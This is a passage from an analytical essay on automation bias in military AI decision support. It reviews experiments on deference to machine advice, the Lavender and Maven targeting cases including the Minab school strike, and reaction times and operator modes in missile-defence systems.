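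The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Participants changed their answer more often if they thought the robot was intelligent or if they had been unsure of their first answer. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

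"Overtrust" is a fair word for following useless advice, but participants had little chance to discover that the advice was useless. Someone who thinks they are right 55 per cent of the time and their partner 90 per cent should expect the two of them to agree in only 54 per cent of rounds (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1), if their mistakes are independent. Six disagreements in twelve rounds would therefore look normal. Participants did overestimate the robot's ability. The online adults rated it 3.78 out of 5 at the task and themselves 2.85, although nobody had shown them any evidence that it was better.

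Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real military targeting. It tested memory, and when the photograph reappeared, it contained nothing participants could use to check their answer. The participants also had no military expertise. The experiment is good evidence that people who are unsure and have nothing to check will defer to a machine that sounds confident, even after seeing pictures of the children a mistake could kill. It is much weaker evidence of how an analyst who can look at the target again would behave.

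### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, so they could check an identification themselves. They practised five times, with feedback each time. Then they did ten harder rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

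In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, so the much higher rates in the robot experiments are not directly comparable. Random advice will contradict people about half the time, however skilled they are. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people in the nine countries must have changed their answer in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

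Reliance on the AI also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least changed their answer to follow the AI about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

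Some people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, though, so changing an answer is not in itself a mistake. The curve shows how reliance varied with background, but not directly how often people relied on the AI too much. The survey also offers some evidence on over-reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were better at telling its good advice from its bad, and their accuracy in using it rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

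Most participants were also poor at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who has just found out that they are guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training, more reason than a trained observer would have.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

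For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. They also estimated how often people followed the AI when its advice was wrong, which was 8.3 per cent of the time for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

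The study found no such difference in algorithm aversion, which it reported in 44.4 per cent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Those figures are probably much too high. The cadets did 516 of these rounds, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them, so the study's count of 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets rejected good advice almost nine times in ten. But cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice, so in most of the 258 rounds they had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The count seems to include people who agreed with the AI. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that cadets resisted bad advice, but little evidence about how often they rejected good advice.

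Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, meaning that their trust came closer to what the adviser deserved. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, and it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public barely responded to either difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description did not predict accuracy, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random. A cadet who trusts a tested system more would presumably also trust one whose manufacturer had exaggerated its tests.

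West Point's training, which includes courses on working with AI, is only one possible explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft (the public scored only 52 per cent in practice), more of them were men, and more had studied science or engineering. They took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The adjusted comparison accounts for some of these differences. It also found that background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. To test that, researchers would have to train some cadets, chosen at random, before the others.

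### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments on the replica with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

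The description closely matches a study that the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports the main finding, that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI. The gap was widest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

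This result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers have repeated that assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

But a preference for human sources is not necessarily algorithm aversion in the strict sense. If the software was less reliable than the officers, participants were right to trust it less. If the two were equally reliable, participants may have trusted the software too little or the officers too much. In Kunduz, wrong answers from people persuaded the gunship crew. Approval rates show which source participants preferred, but judging whether they trusted either one too much would require knowing which strikes were mistaken.

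A reader of Schneier on Security suggested that participants may also have been more careful because researchers were watching. Another reader, who had looked at the paper, reported that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, who reviews a recommendation may affect the decision as much as where the intelligence came from.

### Australian cadets who could see for themselves

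A smaller experiment found no measurable reaction to the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared, carrying a gun in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The cadet could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

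Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software puts on a screen. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision.

In one set of clips, the cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A correct label could have helped them there, but it made no detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust what they see for themselves over what an unfamiliar device reports. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that labels never matter.

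### Why the results differ

| Participants | What they could check the advice against | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 135 students and 423 online adults | Their memory of a brief image | Most gave way when the robot disagreed |
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | A partly hidden aircraft, seen for seconds | They changed 23 per cent of answers after advice |
| 236 West Point cadets and 702 young adults | The same, with all the features visible in the easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often |
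| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More detailed information, in some cases | They trusted human officers more until they had the details |
| 81 Australian cadets | Live-action video of the person | Labels had no detectable effect |

The military participants deferred to machines less than the civilians did, but they also had more information. The Australian cadets could see the stranger's hands, while participants in the robot experiments had nothing on the screen to show whether they or the robot was right. Confidence also mattered within the experiments. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answer on the AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Harder rounds also made people switch more often.

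Time pressure explains less of people's deference to the machine than one might expect. Participants in the robot experiments had unlimited time to answer, yet they deferred more often than people who had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft.

The Israeli results fit the idea that high stakes make people wary of machines. Holbrook and colleagues also tried to make the stakes feel high, but their participants still deferred to the machine. The difference may be whether people think they have a safe choice. Holbrook and colleagues told participants that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so holding fire was no safer than shooting. An officer who doubts a recommendation to bomb a house with a family inside may feel that rejecting it is the cautious option. Distrust of the software and reluctance to kill civilians then lead to the same decision, so it's hard to tell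 them apart.

Participants also knew little about their advisers' accuracy. At most, they knew how much testing an adviser had undergone or that it could be wrong. The feedback in the aircraft practice rounds taught people only about their own skill, not the AI's. In real units, operators would have weeks to learn how often a system is right and what kinds of mistakes it makes, but they could learn this only if someone told them when it had been wrong.

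### What training and explanations can do

None of these studies shows that training reduces automation bias, although the West Point results are encouraging. Training on the task itself may help at least as much as lessons about AI, because people who can recognise an aircraft themselves need the machine's advice less. Operators could also practise with the actual system to learn where it fails. For example, if they know that it confuses bulldozers with tanks at dusk, they can check its recommendations more carefully at that time.

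The evidence on explanations is more direct but hard to interpret. When the Israeli participants saw more detail, the gap between the software and the human officers disappeared. The detail may have helped participants separate sound recommendations from unsound ones, which would be an improvement, or it may only have made every recommendation more convincing, which would be dangerous. To find out which, researchers would have to attach explanations to wrong recommendations and count how many of them people approved.

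Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or overly demanding explanations may increase misplaced trust in a machine among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. This is sensible because people who know the machine's answer may look for reasons to agree with it. But the participants in their own research committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, and most of those it contradicted still changed their answers. Deliberating first probably helps more when people have evidence to weigh.

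### What the experiments leave out

In the robot and aircraft experiments, the advice was about as likely to be wrong as right. No army would knowingly use such an inaccurate targeting system. A good one might be right 95 times in 100, so an operator could approve dozens of sound recommendations before seeing a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Ten or twelve rounds are too few for people to develop the trust they might place in a constantly accurate system, so these experiments may underestimate how much people would rely on a good system after months of use.

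The experiments also leave out long queues of targets and pressure from commanders, and participants did not have to justify rejecting a target to a superior. According to Fortune (2024), anonymous intelligence officers told reporters that they had spent only seconds verifying people listed by Lavender, an Israeli targeting program. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried approvals were probably wrong. A commander who orders staff to accept a program's output could also cause hurried approvals, even if nobody is biased.

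None of the experiments tested errors of omission in any depth. Participants in the aircraft study always gave their own answer first, so they could not overlook an aircraft because the AI had not flagged it. Omission may be the greater danger in war. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an AI that highlights a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, so the software has in effect determined which options the commander considers. A reviewer might assess that building perfectly and never learn about a better target, or about a school that the software left off the map.

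Finally, the participants' decisions in these experiments could not kill anyone. Real consequences might make people more careful, or more willing to shift some of the blame to a machine, and it would be hard to test which ethically.

### How many mistakes a reviewer removes

Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If people approve every recommendation, 10 per cent of the attacks will be mistaken.

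Suppose a reviewer stops half of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the right ones. That is 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 905 the reviewer approves, 50 are wrong, or 5.5 per cent.

A different reviewer sees only the data that misled the program, such as a blurred shape it mistook for a rifle. This reviewer stops only 10 of the wrong recommendations and the same 45 right ones. Of the 945 approvals, 90 are mistaken, or 9.5 per cent. Although a human has approved every attack, the error rate is close to the 10 per cent it would be with no reviewer.

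| | No reviewer | Reviewer with other evidence | Reviewer with the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets stopped | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Right targets stopped | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Attacks approved | 1,000 | 905 | 945 |
| Mistaken attacks | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Share of attacks mistaken | 10% | 5.5% | 9.5% |

These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments measured catch rates that could replace them. A military would need to measure what proportion of the wrong recommendations a reviewer stops and what proportion of the right ones, because the share of attacks that are mistaken falls only if the first proportion is larger. A reviewer who rejected 20 per cent of targets at random would reduce the number of mistaken attacks from 100 to 80, but one attack in ten would still be mistaken. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how well a reviewer is doing.

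When the software is more accurate, a larger share of the reviewer's refusals are unjustified, which makes the job harder. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the better of the two reviewers would stop 10 of the wrong ones and 49 of the right ones. The share of mistaken attacks would fall from 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, but roughly five out of six refusals would be unjustified. A commander looking back at those refusals might conclude that the reviewer was a nuisance and press for quicker approvals. Whether the review was worthwhile would depend on how many civilians the 10 prevented attacks would have killed and what the 49 valid targets went on to do.

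### The value of independent information

The gap between the two reviewers comes from the evidence they can use, and they could be equally intelligent, careful and sceptical of machines. A check works best when it relies on information that the program did not use and that is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

If software has selected a house from phone records, live video of the house is new evidence. It may show children in the yard or an empty ruin, but not who was holding the phone. If the software selected the house from that same video, a person watching it again adds less, and asking a local source or checking the no-strike list would probably be more useful. A second reviewer is likewise worth adding if they have new evidence. If that reviewer caught half of the 50 remaining errors and rejected correct targets as often as the first reviewer did, the share of mistaken attacks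 would fall from 5.5 to about 3 per cent. If both reviewers looked at the same picture, the second might catch hardly any of those errors.

An explanation from the program is only partly independent. It might show that the program relied on a photograph from last month, and a reviewer who knows that the occupants have moved out since then can stop the attack. But the program or its designers determine what the explanation includes. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that analysts who can see some of the inputs still can't tell whether anything has been withheld.

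Reviewers also need the time and authority to use what they know, and the willingness to let evidence change their minds. The Australian cadets had their own view of the target and a second opinion on the screen, but the second opinion did not help when they misjudged the man with the camera. Armed forces could test their own reviewers by occasionally adding a recommendation they know to be wrong to a training queue and counting how many people stop it. Giving half of the reviewers an extra source of information would also show how much it helps.

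## Approving targets in large numbers: Gaza and Iran

A reviewer with independent evidence can catch many of a program's mistakes, but needs time to use that evidence. Decision-support systems tend to reduce this time because they speed up the search for targets more than they speed up the review.

Suppose analysts working by hand find 24 possible targets a day, and three reviewers on eight-hour shifts check them, spending an hour on each. Then the analysts start using software and find 240 a day. The commander can bring in 27 more reviewers, let most of the targets wait, or have the same three people spend six minutes on each. If the headquarters measures success by the number of strikes, the commander will be tempted to cut the review time, and can do so without changing the formal procedure, because a human in the loop still approves every attack.

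Approval becomes a formality when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to refuse. A high approval rate doesn't prove this has happened, since a reviewer who receives well-prepared targets should approve nearly all of them. A better guide is what the reviewer does before approving and whether it could expose a mistake.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said the army used a program called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had allowed this after checking a sample by hand and finding that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the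 magazine's description that these officers often acted as a "rubber stamp".

If the account is accurate, the check was nearly useless, because confirming that a target is male exposes a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. A man who had been given a fighter's old phone, or who shared a fighter's name, would pass. The error rate after review would stay close to 10 per cent.

The number of names doesn't explain such short reviews either. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 officers working eight hours a day could finish in about a month. An army at war may not have 50 officers to spare, but that is a problem of staffing and priorities.

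The Israeli military denied the account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports that targets were approved in seconds.

Both sides may be partly right. The six anonymous officers may have described their own units accurately even if other units worked differently, and some staff may not have followed the rule requiring independent examination. The 20-second review may also have been the last step, after other staff had already studied the person. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected would resolve much of the disagreement.

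### Maven and the first day in Iran

The American military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes it as analysing data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, adds that it ranked targets by priority. Claude, the AI model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, provided an extra layer of reasoning within Maven.

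The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Brennan cites reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), said AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. His remark doesn't show how long officers spent on each approval, since a person can spend an hour studying a file that software assembled in seconds.

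Staffing one reviewing position around the clock takes at least three people on eight-hour shifts. If they approved 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 86 seconds for each.

| Desks | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds each | 4 minutes each |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 7 hours |

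If every target needs two reviewers, such as an intelligence officer and a lawyer, the times halve. The military does not appear to have published how many people approved targets, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, believes the time was far too short. He told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

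The times in the table are also based on work starting when the war does, which is rarely true of fixed targets. Planners had been developing targets in Iran for years. If 20 desks had spent the 30 days before the war on the same 1,000 targets, they would have had more than 14 hours for each. On the day of the strikes, they would only have had to check for changes, and 29 minutes is plenty of time to do that for a target such as a bridge.

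But work done in advance goes out of date. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that some of the intelligence on each target was several years old, and that planners had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. The new sites needed study while the old ones needed rechecking. Even a week's study of a building in 2019 would be of little help if nobody had looked at the building since.

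### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same total, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

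The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, which American forces were attacking, and that CENTCOM officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources gave Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) similar accounts.

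*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a longer investigation that Bloomberg published later. By 2017, the school apparently had walls and separate entrances that cut it off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as military.

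Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing* describes the targeting data as seven years old. If that age and Bloomberg's dates are both right, the data was already wrong when it was new. The same article says that at least one analyst had warned a colleague, years before the strike, that the United States seemed to be targeting a school, but that officials kept revalidating the site as a legitimate target. Revalidation can make an old mistake look more reliable, because people may assume that each official who signed off had checked the data.

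The military had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency". But Bloomberg's sources said that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag the stale intelligence on Minab, and that it didn't. The two reports may concern different software or different stages of the work. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, it is unclear whether people ignored a warning about this site or never received one.

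### Would a look have revealed a school?

None of these accounts describes anyone examining a recent picture of the building before the strike. Bloomberg's sources named outdated satellite imagery as one of the causes, which suggests that nobody did.

A recent picture would probably have been enough to identify the school. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from 1 December 2025, less than three months before the war. It shows a walled-off school with people in front of the building, and grounds and walls that seem to have been repainted since September 2024. A school is easier to recognise in a photograph when you already know that it is one, but the analyst in 2019 noticed the changes without knowing that.

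The same image shows that the IRGC had extended the walls of the compound next door and added gates and what were probably two new guard positions. A hurried reviewer who expected a base and only glanced at the block could have mistaken all of it for one.

So whether a reviewer caught the planners' mistake would have depended on what the reviewer was asked to check. Someone asked only to confirm that the building at these coordinates matched the one in the file would have said yes, because it did. They would have had a good chance of noticing the playground if they had been asked what the building was now used for.

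The features that would have identified the Minab site as a school were permanent, so a month-old photograph would have shown them as clearly as live video. A camera overhead that morning might have shown nobody, because children in a classroom can't be seen from above. Minab is therefore strong evidence for checking targets against current information, but weaker evidence for requiring a human to watch each target at the moment of attack.

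It also bears on the legal duty to verify. Old intelligence may be good enough to locate a building, but it is a poor guide to the building's current use. Human Rights Watch argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Reports since then strengthen that argument, because revealing images existed years before the strike and at least one analyst had understood them. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

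### What Palantir and the Pentagon say

Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets, and that some CENTCOM personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision about Minab.

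These statements are compatible, and together they suggest how the mistake went undetected. The database supplied a wrong label, and the software passed it on. The people approving the list may have assumed the intelligence was sound because the software didn't flag a problem. If so, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

The reported findings on the strike list old intelligence and cuts in civilian-protection staff as well as reliance on Maven, so headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) are too simple. The wrong label was years older than the war, and planners in 1999 bombed the wrong building in Belgrade without any such software. Maven may have helped turn an old database error into a strike too quickly for anyone to catch it.

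The Pentagon's own account is long overdue. Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to KEYT, and an official said the later delay was needed to examine failures going back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the document until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November, and there was no sign of it by early December. The closest the military has come to accepting responsibility is saying that the deaths "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

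The Yeshiva World, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM staff now draw on more open-source information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

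The open-source information may be the most useful of these changes, because it gives reviewers evidence from outside the military's own database. The automatic flags are harder to judge. They can find contradictions only in material the system can read, so a note in an unconnected system, like the analyst's in 2019, could still go unnoticed. Reviewers may also come to rely on the flags and look less closely at targets without one. Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself.

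Larry Lewis, whose CNA study traced many civilian deaths in Afghanistan to misidentification, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decided. By that standard, the military would need to count how many listed sites the new checks have removed and how many mistaken strikes have happened despite them.

### Testimony in Congress

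Five witnesses told members of the House of Representatives on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reports. They were testifying at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts. None represented CENTCOM or Palantir, so the hearing was more useful for its arguments than for facts about how officers had approved targets in Iran. But the witnesses' main claim doesn't depend on inside knowledge. The Pentagon responds to concerns about Maven by saying that humans make the decisions, and the witnesses could accept that and still ask what those humans knew.

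Feldstein, one of the five, later gave O'Connor a second reason for concern besides the short reviews. When one system does most of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a design flaw can have outsized effects. A program that treats everything inside a base's old boundary as military could repeat that mistake at every base in the country, whereas an analyst who misreads a photograph gets one target wrong. Reviewers who each see a few targets might not notice the pattern, even if they had an hour for each one.

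It can be hard for a decision-maker to know where evidence came from, as in a case CNN reported two days after the hearing. By Keating's account, the American military was preparing to board a Chinese ship it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and the report didn't explain how. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. A commander in that position would be approving a human analyst's report, and might not know that AI had produced its central claim.

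### Which limits come from the technology

The technology has limits. Cloud can hide a site from satellites for days, and Maven was limited to the records it received. A commander also can't use software to determine how many mistaken strikes a campaign should risk for the sake of speed.

Most of the failures reported at Minab had more to do with staffing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to dismantle most of its units for reducing civilian harm, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Their staff fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

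Suppose it takes 15 minutes to compare a fixed target with a recent satellite image and ask what people now use the building for. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 250 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in two and a half days, while one person would need 25. The 15 minutes is a guess, and difficult sites would take longer, but even an hour for each target would take the old team of ten only ten days, which is a small amount of work for a campaign that planners had prepared over years.

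Other limits were matters of policy. Commanders decided how many targets to hit on the first day, and somebody allowed officials to bypass warnings about old intelligence. Commanders have sound military reasons to start fast. Air defences are most vulnerable before the enemy expects an attack, and mobile launchers may disperse within hours. A commander who waits for perfect information could lose aircraft or allow missiles to hit a city.

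Those reasons apply much less to a building beside a naval base. By July, Cooper had reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which suggests that delaying strikes on doubtful fixed sites by a few days would have done little harm. A headquarters could require a recent image of every building on its list and postpone strikes on any that lacked one, while still attacking launchers and radars immediately.

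Software could help with this work as well as add to it. A program that finds 1,000 targets in a day could presumably also compare 1,000 sites with last month's images and send the doubtful ones to a person. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. So far there is little sign that faster targeting prevents such harm by itself. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but this doesn't prove that the software was the cause, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed at the same time.

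## Defence against missiles and drones, where people have seconds

A ship's crew may have less than a minute to identify an incoming missile, whereas a commander can postpone bombing a doubtful building for a few days. Even people who want a human to select every target often make an exception for such urgent cases, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do for supervised defences against missiles. Whether the exception is sound depends on how little time crews have and on what their weapons hit by mistake.

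### How many seconds a crew has

The time available depends on how far away the crew detects the threat, how far away they must stop it, and how fast it is flying:

time = (detection distance − stopping distance) ÷ speed

The curve of the Earth usually limits how far away a ship can detect a sea-skimming missile. In ordinary air, a radar can see an object out to about 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres up can therefore see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. Suppose the crew must destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship, because wreckage from a closer hit could still strike it. They have about 85 seconds if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and about 28 seconds if it flies at 900.

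The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a steady track, and an interceptor takes just over 3 seconds to reach the 2-kilometre point, the crew have about 72 seconds to decide against the slower missile and 15 against the faster one. That allows only one shot, at the last possible moment. To leave time for a second shot, with five seconds in between to see whether the first one worked, they must decide within about a minute against the slower missile. Against the faster one, they would have to fire the first interceptor about four seconds after detection, before the radar had a steady track.

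When several missiles arrive together, an officer has less time for each. One who has to approve four shots in turn gets 18 seconds per shot against the slower missiles and less than 4 against the faster ones. A second officer would double those times if the two could avoid working on the same missile.

Placing the radar higher helps more. For an aircraft circling at 8,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is nearly 380 kilometres away, which would turn 28 seconds into about seven minutes if the radar were powerful enough to detect the missile at that distance. How much time people have therefore depends partly on which sensors a navy sends and whether they are working.

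In January 2024 a Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, destroyed it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Such missiles travel at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, according to Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024), so they cover a nautical mile in about six seconds.

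### Approving a shot and vetoing one

In manual mode, the Phalanx computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer finds the threat, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, but an operator can override it.

The larger American systems offer similar choices. Aegis is the Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and guiding interceptors to them, and Patriot is the Army's equivalent on land. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the modes of both. The table also covers Phalanx.

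| Who does what | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track and orders the shot | – | Manual identification | Manual identification | No shot |
| Software picks out the threat and a person fires | Manual | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | No shot |
| Software picks out the threat and fires, and a person can halt it | Automatic | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | The weapon fires |

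The mode names are misleading. "Manual" on a Phalanx resembles "semi-automatic" on a Patriot, because software still does the identification. None of the systems has a separate supervised mode. The mode in the last row is supervised if someone is watching the screen and fully automatic if everyone has left the room, but the machine behaves the same way in both cases.

The last column shows the difference between approving shots and being able to veto them. A slow operator may let the missile through if each shot needs approval, or may let the weapon fire at something it shouldn't if the operator only has a veto. Suppose the software is ready to fire 10 seconds after detection, and the operator needs 15 seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft. An operator who must approve the shot, and waits until sure, will save the aircraft, but one with only a veto will recognise it five seconds after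 the interceptor has launched.

Designers could make the veto more useful by having the weapon pause before it fires. A 15-second pause would be feasible against the slower missile in the ship example, but it would use up all the decision time against the faster one.

### The Vincennes

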